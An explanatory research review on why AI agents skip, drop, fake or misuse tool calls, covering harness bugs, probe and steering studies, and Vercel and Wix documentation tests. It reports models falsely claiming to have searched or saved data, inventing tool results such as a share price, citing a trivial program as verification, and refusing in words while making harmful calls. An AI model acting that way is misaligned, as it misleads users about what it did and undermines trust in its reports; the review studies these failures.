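Training may be why a model promises a tool call and then ends its turn without making it. Chatbots learn partly from ratings of their replies. "One moment please!" sounds helpful, and a rater who sees only the text will score it the same whether or not a call follows. Shin (2026) argues in *The Compliance Gap* that a gap between words and behaviour is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour, and offers a theorem to that effect. In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to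 follow a set procedure in all ten trials and bypassed it each time.

The theorem applies only where its premise holds, and developers now train many models on tasks where the calls matter. OpenAI says that GPT-4.1's training included many examples of agents solving problems. Shin also found that removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent. The model's training was the same in both conditions, so it can't be the whole explanation.

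Two remarks by developers give the idea some indirect support. OpenAI says its three reminders move GPT-4.1 out of a "chatbot-like state". *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice model, explains that the model may tell the user that work is starting before it calls a tool, and that its training penalises premature promises. Its developers evidently think training can reduce empty promises. Nobody has shown that ratings of reassuring text caused the fault in GPT-4.1.

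#### Malformed and dropped calls

The evidence for technical causes is much better. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 models, most of them fairly old, with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The models wrote their actions as lines of text instead of structured calls, and a program called a parser extracted them.

The prompt named and described the tools but left out the names of their inputs, so the models had to guess them. Some wrote "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes", or copied the word "param" from the example. In one set of 175 runs, GPT-4o-mini sent at least one invalid call in 79 runs, and no call ran in 95. A user who saw only the final text could not have known that the model had tried to call a tool.

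Dropped calls were even more common. The parser first checked for a line beginning "Final Answer:" and ended the run if it found one. Nothing made the model stop after writing an action, so it could write an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness then accepted the answer and never ran the action. One of the commercial models made no successful tool request in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the harness had dropped a call this way.

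The model and the harness produce the failure together, as Gurram concludes. The model wrote an answer containing a temperature or an appointment before any tool could have returned one, and the harness then dropped the action. Other models worked with the same harness. GPT-4o, for example, used a tool in all 50 of its runs and invented nothing. Changing the interface can also make a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 percent with structured calls.

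Current products mostly use structured calls, which should make this fault less common. But when a model is said to have "failed to call the tool", the interface may be the cause. Changing the interface reduced the number of Qwen2.5-14B's runs without a call by more than four fifths.

### Doubt in the reasoning, and no search

Reasoning models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows a model deciding not to search. ByteDance's *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a family of models that work with images and search tools, gives an example. The question included a picture of a lunar rover and asked on which day in 2024 the rover's cancellation was announced.

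The model identified NASA's VIPER rover but wrote that it could not use the internet directly and would have to rely on memory, although it had a search tool. In its reasoning, it considered 28 August, two dates in September and one in October, wrote "I'm really not sure", and chose 28 August. The final answer gave that date as fact and attributed the announcement to a NASA official. The correct date was 17 July.

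ByteDance correctly notes that the Pistis model expressed uncertainty but never followed it with a tool call. The model failed at an earlier step than GPT-4.1, which announced an action and didn't carry it out. The Pistis model never announced a search because it had written that searching was impossible. Telling it to carry out the actions it announces would not have helped, but reminding it that it had a search tool might have.

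The remark about the internet also may not have caused the decision. Written reasoning is generated text, and the model might have skipped the search for some other reason, so other researchers use probes to look for the decision in a model's internal activations. ByteDance does mention that training can discourage searching, because websites often block automated visitors and the model learns to use a page-reading tool less when it keeps failing.

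The example comes from a manual review of failures, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Complete failure to search was probably rare, at least in one test of an improved harness on 500 search questions. In 497 of those runs, the model tried to record a candidate answer, on average after two or three searches or similar steps. The improved harness also requires the model to review its evidence at checkpoints, but these come after the first results arrive, so a model that never searches would not reach them.

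### Searches that a model claims to have made

A false claim to have made a tool call is harder to notice than an announced call that is never made, because the user receives an answer and has no reason to wait. Tang and colleagues found that false claims about actions other than searching were common in small models. When these models had a tool for saving information between conversations, they claimed in 10.4 percent of their replies to have saved something but had made no call to save it. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of this kind in 5,860 responses.

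*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 148 trials that tested whether models' claims to have searched were true. The trials covered five open models: three versions of Llama, Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2. The prompts asked for information such as the current weather in Tokyo, sometimes with tools available and sometimes without. A program looked for phrases such as "I searched" and checked them against the model's actual tool calls.

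| Model | Replies with a false claim of tool use |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% |

The post names only Qwen3 as failing and says that the Llama models passed, but Llama 4 Scout has the same rate as Qwen3. With 6 to 14 trials per condition, as the author acknowledges, the percentages are very imprecise. A rate of 16.7 percent could be two replies out of twelve, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 48 percent. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23 percent. Phrase matching would also miss any false claim worded differently.

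In one reply from the post, Qwen3 was asked for Apple's current share price with no tools available. In its reasoning, it wrote that it needed a tool for share prices and had checked and found one available. It then answered that the price was $193.67. This visible answer did not mention a search, but a user would reasonably assume that a "current" price came from one. The Pistis model made the opposite mistake, writing that it had no search tool when it had one. Both models then invented a precise answer.

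#### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented data

A model with tools can give a wrong answer because it didn't call a tool or because it didn't use the result of the call. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures using 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In the first group, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model might remember. An answer with the remembered value therefore shows that the model didn't use the tool's result, even if it made the call.

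Each model could make a call, received the simulated result and then had to answer. A fixed set of rules and two language models classified every response, and the majority decided. Results for five of the 19 models show the range:

| Share of the tasks that required a tool | Correct | No valid call | Called, ignored the result | Called, added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
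| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

A missing call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. When a model made the call, it usually used the result. This suggests the decision to call, or the form of the call, deserves more attention than what happens afterwards, at least on single questions with a clean result.

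The "no valid call" column would count silent answers from memory, calls announced or claimed but never made, and malformed calls, which this section has kept apart. Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest that combining them matters. It called a tool on 98 percent of the tasks that needed none, but made no valid call on 21 percent of the tasks that needed one. Some of those missing calls were probably failed attempts rather than decisions not to use a tool.

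Soni left two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the ranking because they made no clean calls. In several answers, they still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The answer format prescribed in the prompt may have encouraged this wording, and the software may also have failed to recognise mistral-7b's calls. The last column of the table covers only data that a model added after a real call, so it leaves out results invented without one. Its low figures therefore don't show that models rarely invent search results.

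Gurram measured how often models invented results in runs where no tool had returned anything. GPT-4o did so in none of its runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash in 38.5 percent and Hermes-3, a small open model, in 42.5 percent. These rates are lower bounds, because the automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. They also come from the harness that dropped calls, so they are weak evidence about products with a better harness.

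Readers did not reliably catch the invented results. Three annotators marked 100 of Gurram's runs as right or wrong, using short descriptions of each task. In eight runs, the agent used no tool but described a plausible result, and most of the annotators accepted it. The annotators probably weren't careless, since they agreed closely with one another, but the text lacked the information they needed to judge the result.

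A tool call in the log does not prove that the model checked its answer. In another failure from the *Pistis Technical Report*, the model had to count how many items in a chart were preferred by more than 90 percent of people. It guessed three, wrote a program that only printed the number 3, and cited the output as confirmation. The correct answer was zero. Because the model did make a call, checking its claim required reading the program as well as looking for a call in the log.

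### Refusing in text and acting through a tool

A model can also do the reverse, refusing a request in words but making the call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in all six of the leading models they tested, and found 219 cases even under instructions that stressed safety. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, tested 30 models on unethical workplace requests. In 8.57 percent of the cases where a model made a call that could have had a real effect, it made a harmful call and also refused or objected. That rate is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and a human reader agreed with only about two thirds of the cases it put in this category. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, so in some of their cases the model may have made the call first, seen the result and only then declined, though someone reading only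 that message would still have thought it had made no call.

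## Models that register the need for a tool and do not call it

A model's text is poor evidence of why it did not search, so Cheng and colleagues looked for the decision in models' internal activations. They conclude that models often register the need for a tool and then do not call it, and that this knowing–doing gap causes most wrong decisions about tools. Their evidence is good for arithmetic but much weaker for factual questions, which are the ones that matter for search.

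### Need measured for each model

Cheng and colleagues measured the need for a tool separately for each model, because a question can be easy for one model and impossible for another. They used the ten unaided tries described earlier and counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. Earlier studies usually gave each question the same label for every model, for example marking a request for today's weather as needing a tool and a request for a paraphrase as not needing one.

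The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for 4,000 generated arithmetic problems, which ranged from sums such as 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers, and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. In a separate run with the tool available, the study recorded whether each model called it. Depending on the model, the decision to call the tool did not match the need for it on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions.

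The published counts also show how much a model's calls depended on its needs:

| Call rate | TruthfulQA, search needed | TruthfulQA, not needed | Arithmetic, calculator needed | Arithmetic, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% (69 of 215) | 18% (108 of 602) | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% (103 of 256) | 34% (189 of 561) | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% (98 of 228) | 21% (122 of 589) | 26% | 14% |
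| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% (58 of 222) | 17% (104 of 595) | 25% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B searched more often when it needed to, but it still skipped about two thirds of the necessary searches. Qwen3-4B searched almost as often when it didn't need to as when it did. Llama-3.1-8B responded to need the most on TruthfulQA, but it still failed to search on more than half of the questions that required it. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less often on problems it couldn't solve reliably than on problems it could. A general eagerness or reluctance to use tools can't explain these results, because Qwen3-8B overused the calculator and underused search.

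The mismatch rate is a crude measure because it counts skipping a needed search the same as making an unnecessary one. All four models would have had lower mismatch rates on TruthfulQA if they had never searched, with Qwen3-8B's falling from 31 percent to 26. Users would not want a model that never searches, though, because a wrong answer is usually worse than an unnecessary search.

The rule for need is also strict, because one failure in ten tries is enough for a question to count as needing a tool. A model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of failing at least once in ten tries, so the question will probably count. At the prices in the swimming baths example, a perfect search would only break even on that question, so skipping the search would not be a mistake.

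The share of missed searches that involve questions the model usually gets right varies by model. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, 22.6 percent of questions were labelled as needing a search with five tries and 27.1 percent with fifteen, so most of the questions it ever failed were ones it failed fairly often. For Llama-3.2-3B the share rose from 20.0 to 33.3 percent, so many of the questions labelled as needing a search were ones it usually got right. Cheng and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on the number of tries, but they checked only the share of questions labelled as needing a tool and didn't repeat the analysis of activations that follows.

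### The two probes

As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, written *h*. The probe for need multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

probe output = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. An output above one half means "tool needed". Cheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They trained each probe on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. They trained a second set of probes in the same way to predict whether the model would call a tool.

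Plain accuracy would flatter the probe for need. Qwen3-8B needed no search on 74 percent of TruthfulQA, so a probe that always answered "not needed" would be right 74 percent of the time. The authors therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for uninformative ones and negative for predictions that tend to be the wrong way round:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

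*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct "needed" and "not needed" predictions, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong ones. The same formula can score the model's behaviour if we count each call as a prediction that the tool was needed. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, *TP* is 69, *TN* is 494, *FP* is 108 and *FN* is 146, so the score is 0.15. The other three models score between 0.06 and 0.23.

On arithmetic, the probe for need scored above 0.4 across large parts of most models, while the models' calls scored between −0.07 and 0.22. The activations therefore contained information about need that the calls did not reflect. On TruthfulQA, the probe reached 0.4 in far fewer places, mostly in the middle and late layers of the Llama models near the end of the question. The probe's best scores are somewhat inflated because they come from trying hundreds of positions on about 246 test questions,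 but chance alone would not produce 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to what is visible in the question. A long arithmetic expression looks hard, whereas the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a given model knows the answer. This explanation seems right, but it weakens the arithmetic result as evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe might be detecting the length of the expression. The poor result on TruthfulQA is ambiguous too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. The models may therefore register their ignorance of a fact in a form the probe can't detect, or they may not register it at all.

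The probe for action did well nearly everywhere on both sets of questions. This is less surprising, since the model's next token depends on these same activations. Pushing the activations along the direction this probe found, a technique called steering, also changed behaviour in cases where the call did not match the need. On arithmetic, steering corrected at least 94.5 percent of the wrong decisions in both steered models. On TruthfulQA, it produced the missing call in 98.4 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 66.2 percent for Qwen3-8B.

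They ran no such test on the probe for need, reasoning that a model's internal recognition has no visible output to check, so the evidence for it "remains correlational". But the tool call is a visible output that would be informative. If pushing the activations towards "needed" left the call rate unchanged, that would be direct evidence that the model does not use this information when deciding whether to call the tool.

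### Two directions at a right angle

Cheng and colleagues offer a geometric argument instead. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, one pointing from "not needed" to "needed" and the other from "no call" to "call". The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle. If they are at a right angle, moving the activations along the "needed" direction does not change the action probe's score.

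In the middle layers, the two directions were fairly well aligned for some models, especially the Qwen models on arithmetic. The alignment disappeared in the late layers at the question's last token, where the model generates its first word or its tool call. In Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, the cosines between the two directions at the final layer were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

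One proposed explanation for why models recognize the need for a tool but do not call it is that the internal directions representing recognition and action are nearly perpendicular. The angle is weak evidence for this explanation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The two probes were also trained on labels that were only weakly related, because whether the models called a tool depended little on whether they needed one. The probes' directions would therefore differ in any case. The angle between them is expected given the mismatch between need and tool calls, but it doesn't explain that mismatch.

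### Tracing the errors and repairing them

To find out where decisions go wrong, Cheng and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no values for each question: whether the model actually needed the tool, whether the probe for need indicated so at the last token and last layer, and whether the model called the tool. In the two models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the largest group of errors came from questions where the probe was right but the model did the opposite of what it indicated. Errors where the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it were much rarer.

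They also asked whether the mismatches came from uncertainty. For each question, they compared the probe's output with the call probability described earlier, which is above one half when the model makes a call. Many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they concluded that low confidence was not the cause. But the probe's confidence can differ from the model's, because a probe can give extreme values when it fits its training examples too closely.

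The tracing may have the same problem, because it seems to include the questions used to train the probe. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, and a probe with that many weights can perfectly fit the roughly 570 TruthfulQA questions in the training set, whatever they contain. The probe's readings would then look right almost every time, so nearly every mismatch would appear to arise between recognition and action.

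The attempted repair, called probe-guided decoding, allows a check because it used only held-out questions. The software forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe read "needed" and blocked the call when the probe read "not needed". The last column below gives the approximate mismatch rate of a model that never calls the tool, calculated from the full sets of questions.

| | Mismatch before | Mismatch with the probe in control | Mismatch if the model never called |
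|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 28% |

The repair worked in all four cases, although removing the calculator would have produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. When the probe controls whether the model calls the tool, the outcome always matches the probe's reading, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate on new questions.

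If the tracing used equally good probes, each original mismatch arose either because the probe's reading was wrong or because the model acted against a correct reading. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, wrong readings can account for at most 9.42 of the 41.58 points, so at least three quarters of the mismatches arose between recognition and action. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is at least 61 percent. On TruthfulQA, wrong readings could account for up to 19.92 of Qwen3-8B's 30.49 points, so the share that arose between recognition and action could be as low as about a third. For Llama-3.1-8B, it could be as low as 45 percent. The claim that most errors come after recognition therefore holds on new arithmetic problems, but the held-out figures don't establish it for factual questions.

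### Whether better-timed calls give better answers

Cheng and colleagues measured whether the repair made tool calls match the need for them, but not whether it improved the answers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They tested six Qwen and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on 2,250 tasks in arithmetic, factual lookup and tracing procedures such as computer code. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it in a run without one.

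The study's probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. Its software then began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue. On average across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B lost much more accuracy than the average, falling from 79.5 to 69.7 percent.

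The main fault in those tasks was over-use, but under-use appeared in a separate set of 450 tasks that required three dependent steps. The method raised the number of calls Llama-3.3-70B made on this set from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4 to 80.3 percent, so the missing calls had reduced its accuracy. But telling the model that tool use was mandatory raised its accuracy to 77.8 percent without a probe.

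Llama-3.3-70B showed a fault similar to GPT-4.1's. When instructed to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it described the calls it intended to make but made none, and its accuracy on the single-step tasks fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent. A probe could still identify which tasks needed a tool. The failure therefore occurred between the written intention and a valid call, which is consistent with a knowing–doing gap but also with difficulty producing the required format.

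The probe was also a better guide to when a tool was needed than the model's own statements. When Sun and colleagues used the probe to decide when Qwen3-4B called a tool, the model got 90.4 percent of tasks right at about 0.76 calls per task. At the same call rate, it got 87.1 percent right when they used its own answer about whether it could manage without a tool. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a similar difference in four model families, where probes were more reliable than the models' own answers at identifying what kind of outside help a request needed.

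These probes may still be responding to what the task looks like, a possibility Sun and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. The hard lookup tasks involved invented places and events, while the easy ones asked for facts such as the capital of France. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, where difficulty is less visible, probes trained on the same kind of question reached only 0.64 to 0.84, consistent with the weak TruthfulQA results.

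### Strong signals from obvious cases

Some earlier studies reported much clearer internal signals, but they used fixed labels for whether a tool was needed. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a method that asks a model whether it needs a tool and uses a probe to decide whether to trust the reply. The probe scores the first word of the reply, "Yes" or "No". Correct and incorrect replies tend to get different scores, so MeCo sets one threshold for "Yes" and another for "No" and reverses replies whose scores fall on the wrong side.

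On the Metatool questions, with a short prompt, MeCo, which uses a probe on the model's activations, raised the share of correct decisions about tool use from 58.3 to 74.0 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 68.8 to 79.6 percent for Llama-3-70B. On a retrieval test with 150 questions about recent news, which needed a search, and 150 about well-known facts, which did not, it raised Llama-3-8B from 63 to 76 percent. Most of that gain did not depend on the probe, since a tuned threshold on the probability of the word "Yes" reached 75 percent without using the activations. MeCo's evaluation also scored replies to a question about tools rather than actual calls, so it can't show whether a model that registers the need for a tool goes on to call it.

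*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal signal that a tool was needed with its actual tool calls, and found a large gap, which the paper calls the "Lazy Agent" failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, a probe almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. Yet the model called a tool on only 11 percent of the requests that needed one, and on 15 percent of those that didn't.

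Each half of that result has a less striking explanation. Wang and colleagues built the requests from public collections of questions and instructions, using separate filtering rules for mathematics, code, search and translation. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of request, without any information about what the model can do. A call counted only if the output contained a specific tag that Qwen models don't normally use, and the model never produced that tag without a system prompt. Wang and colleagues note that strict formats can hide an intention to call, so some of the "laziness" may be unfamiliarity with the format.

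Their experiment comes close to the causal test that Cheng and colleagues left out. They took the model's average activations for requests that needed a tool, subtracted the average for requests that did not, and added the difference to the model's activations at layer 18. This raised the probability of the tokens that begin a call by about 5.5 percentage points, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. The signal for need, or something that accompanies it in these requests, can therefore influence whether the model makes a call.

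The full method adds the direction when a probe predicts with high confidence that the model needs a tool, subtracts it when the probe predicts with high confidence that it doesn't, and otherwise makes no change. At the strongest setting, the call rate rose from 11 to 35 percent on requests that needed a tool and fell from 15 to 5 percent on the others. The probe was essential because adding the direction every time made the model call a tool on half of the requests that needed none. Even with the best version, the model missed almost two thirds of the necessary calls, although the probe had identified nearly all of them.

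### What a probe can establish

The difference between these studies makes it hard to conclude that models know when they need a tool. The signal is strongest when the request makes the need obvious, but the probe may then be detecting only the type of request. The signal is weak when the need depends on what a particular model remembers.

Even a strong signal may not affect behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, warns that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some activations in the final layer, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. Replacing certain activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes could hardly read the count from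 them.

A better test is to remove the signal for need that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues that did this for other properties and found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not indicate how much the model relies on it. If removing the signal made a model's calls less appropriate, the model must have been using it. If nothing changed, it would be wrong to describe the probe's finding as the model "knowing" that it needs a tool.

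Probes are also less accurate on the steps of longer agent tasks. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS identified 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not, so it was right about three quarters of the time. Software that used this probe to force or block calls would introduce many new errors.

### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

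In the *ASA* study and the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the models decided whether to call a tool at the start of their reply. Reasoning models write at length first, which could give them a chance to notice that they need one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these models have already decided when they start writing.

One study trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool, rather than whether it needed one. The requests came from two benchmarks that include cases where the model should not call a tool, for example because no suitable one is available. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted its decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for every combination of model and benchmark. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning,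 then rose until it was nearly perfect at the end.

A further experiment steered the models by pushing their activations towards calling a tool when they had not called one, or away from it when they had, on 100 requests for each condition. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, while a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

The written reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the reasoning before and after steering and classified the changes. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to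 calling a tool, and they classified 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions to support the call.

This makes the Pistis model's remark about having no internet access seem an even less reliable explanation. But it doesn't show that ordinary reasoning merely justifies decisions already made. Steering continued while the model was writing, so it affected the reasoning throughout. In the unsteered runs, the early and final predictions agreed in over 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning could still have changed a fair number of decisions. The prompt is also often enough to determine the decision on these benchmarks. A probe that detected the lack of a music player could predict the decision before the model had made one.

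*Why2Speak* (2026) addressed that last problem in a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent, by comparing its probes' predictions with predictions based on the text alone. With reasoning turned off, the probe predicted the decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and far better than the text did. With a model trained to reason first, the probe was barely better than the text until near the end of the reasoning, when its AUROC rose to 0.976, so the decision seems to have formed during the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found the opposite for decisions to refuse harmful requests. In four reasoning models, the outcome was mostly settled after a fifth of the reasoning. The timing of a decision evidently depends on the model's training and the task, and neither study examined search.

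### Larger and newer models

Most of the direct evidence for a knowing–doing gap comes from small models. Cheng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B and found the same pattern in the probes as in the small models. The probe for need reached 0.4 at 86 percent of the positions they examined on arithmetic and at 40 percent on TruthfulQA. They did not report how often the model's tool calls matched its need for them, so their results don't show whether the larger model also fails to call tools it needs.

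Outsiders can't inspect the activations of newer commercial models, so the available evidence is the models' written output. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, without letting them act, and separately gave them the same tasks to carry out. The table shows how often a model correctly identified what a task required but acted wrongly when carrying it out. The error could be a missing call or the wrong tool in tasks that required tools, and was an unnecessary call in tasks that required none, such as translation.

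| Right judgment, wrong action | Tasks that required tools | Tasks that required none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 43.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 4.3% | 19.9% |

Reasoning made a large difference to Qwen3-235B, which often named the right tools but failed to use them properly when it didn't reason. The newer reasoning models mostly show the opposite problem, calling a tool after judging that they don't need one. This fits the results for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which rarely skipped a necessary search on questions about old facts but often made an unnecessary one.

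The tasks that required tools had obvious reasons for needing them, such as live data or access to a private account. A model can recognise these needs from the request, as it can with a question about today's weather. The tasks don't test the harder case of the swimming baths, where the model has to detect that its own memory of an ordinary fact is unreliable.

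## How the wording of an instruction changes whether agents look things up

Steering a model's activations requires access to its weights, so most developers who want an agent to look things up can only change the text it reads, such as its instructions and tool descriptions. Changing that text can have large effects, but most tests have measured how often an agent looks things up, and few have checked whether it does so on the right tasks.

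### Documentation that an agent has to open

Next.js is a framework for building websites, developed by Vercel. Version 16 added features too recent to be in the training data of the models then in use. A coding agent that doesn't know these features writes code that fails or uses older methods. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a January 2026 test of two ways to supply the missing documentation.

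The first way was a skill, a package of instructions and documents on one subject. The agent starts with only the skill's name and a short description, and reads the rest only if it opens the skill. Deciding to open a skill is much like deciding to search the web, because the agent has to recognise that it needs information it hasn't seen.

Vercel's second method used AGENTS.md, a text file of standing instructions in the project folder. The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt on every turn. Vercel added an index to the file that listed each documentation file and its location.

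| Setup | Cases in which the agent opened the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | – | 53% |
| Skill, no instruction to use it | 44% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | over 95% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | – | 100% |

Without an instruction, the agent did not open the skill in 56 percent of cases, and its pass rate was no higher than the 53 percent it reached with no documentation. The unopened skill, which Vercel blames, can't be the whole explanation, because the agent did open the skill in the other 44 percent of cases. If those had been tasks it would otherwise fail, and the documentation had helped, the pass rate would have risen well above 53 percent. Either the agent mostly opened the skill on tasks it could already do, or it opened the skill and failed anyway.

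### The same skill in a different order

Vercel raised the pass rate to 79 percent by instructing the agent to explore the project's structure and then invoke the skill before writing any code. It also tried a blunter wording, "You MUST invoke the skill", which led to worse code. With that wording, the agent read the documentation first, followed its patterns closely and missed what the project itself required.

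In one example from Vercel, a task about the Next.js feature "use cache" required changes to a page and to the project's configuration file. With the blunt wording, the agent wrote the page correctly but didn't change the configuration. With the wording that put exploring first, it did both.

The agent consulted the same documentation under both wordings, so the difference can't come from whether it looked the feature up. A plausible reason is that each step depends on what the agent has already read. If it starts with the documentation, it can build its plan around the example there and then has little reason to check the rest of the project, whereas an agent that starts with the project already knows about the configuration file when it reads how the feature works.

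The two wordings differ in more than order, though, because only one asks the agent to explore the project. To isolate the effect of order, Vercel would need to compare "explore, then invoke" with "invoke, then explore". Exploring might also improve the code without any documentation. Vercel didn't test that, so part of the rise from 53 to 79 percent may not be due to the skill.

### How strong Vercel's evidence is

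Vercel does not report separate pass rates for the two wordings. The comparison and the 56 percent figure may also come from Vercel's first set of tests, which had ambiguous prompts and focused on features that models already knew. Vercel describes the comparison before explaining that these problems led it to build a better set.

The article doesn't give the number of tasks, but every pass rate matches a fraction of 19, so there were probably 19. In that case, the agent passed four more tasks with the index than with the skill and an instruction. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The agent passed nine more tasks with the index than without documentation, which would happen by chance only about one time in 250. The evidence that the index helped is good, but the evidence that it beat a skill the agent opens is weak. Vercel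 also suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because one of its measures fell from 63 to 58 percent, but that would be a difference of only one task out of 19.

The article also doesn't name the model. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* notes that Vercel's chart labels the index "Claude.md". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file of that name, so the test probably used Claude Code.

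Vercel has an interest in the result because it was testing documentation for its own product and offers a command that installs the index, but it says it had expected skills to perform better.

Vercel's main explanation is that the index leaves the agent no decision to make. This is only partly true, because the index lists the documentation files without their contents, and the agent still has to open the right one. The index also contained an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" over what the model had learned in training. The best setup therefore combined a visible list of topics with a new instruction, and Vercel didn't test the two separately or report how often the agent opened the files.

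### Other tests of skills

Wix, which has a website-building platform, describes a larger test on its own product in *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*. Agents built extensions for the platform or wrote scripts that used it. Some had only Wix's skills, and others fetched pages from its ordinary documentation. Agents completed 78 percent of the extension tasks with skills and 85 percent with an improved version of the documentation, though the article gives the latter figure as 87 percent elsewhere. Both groups completed 80 percent of the script tasks.

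The comparison favoured the documentation because Wix had corrected it after studying where agents failed. The agents also judged their own success, which is weak evidence because models often claim to have done things they haven't. If Wix split the 250 runs evenly across its two kinds of task and three setups, each figure comes from about 42 runs, and the seven-point gap is a difference of about three runs.

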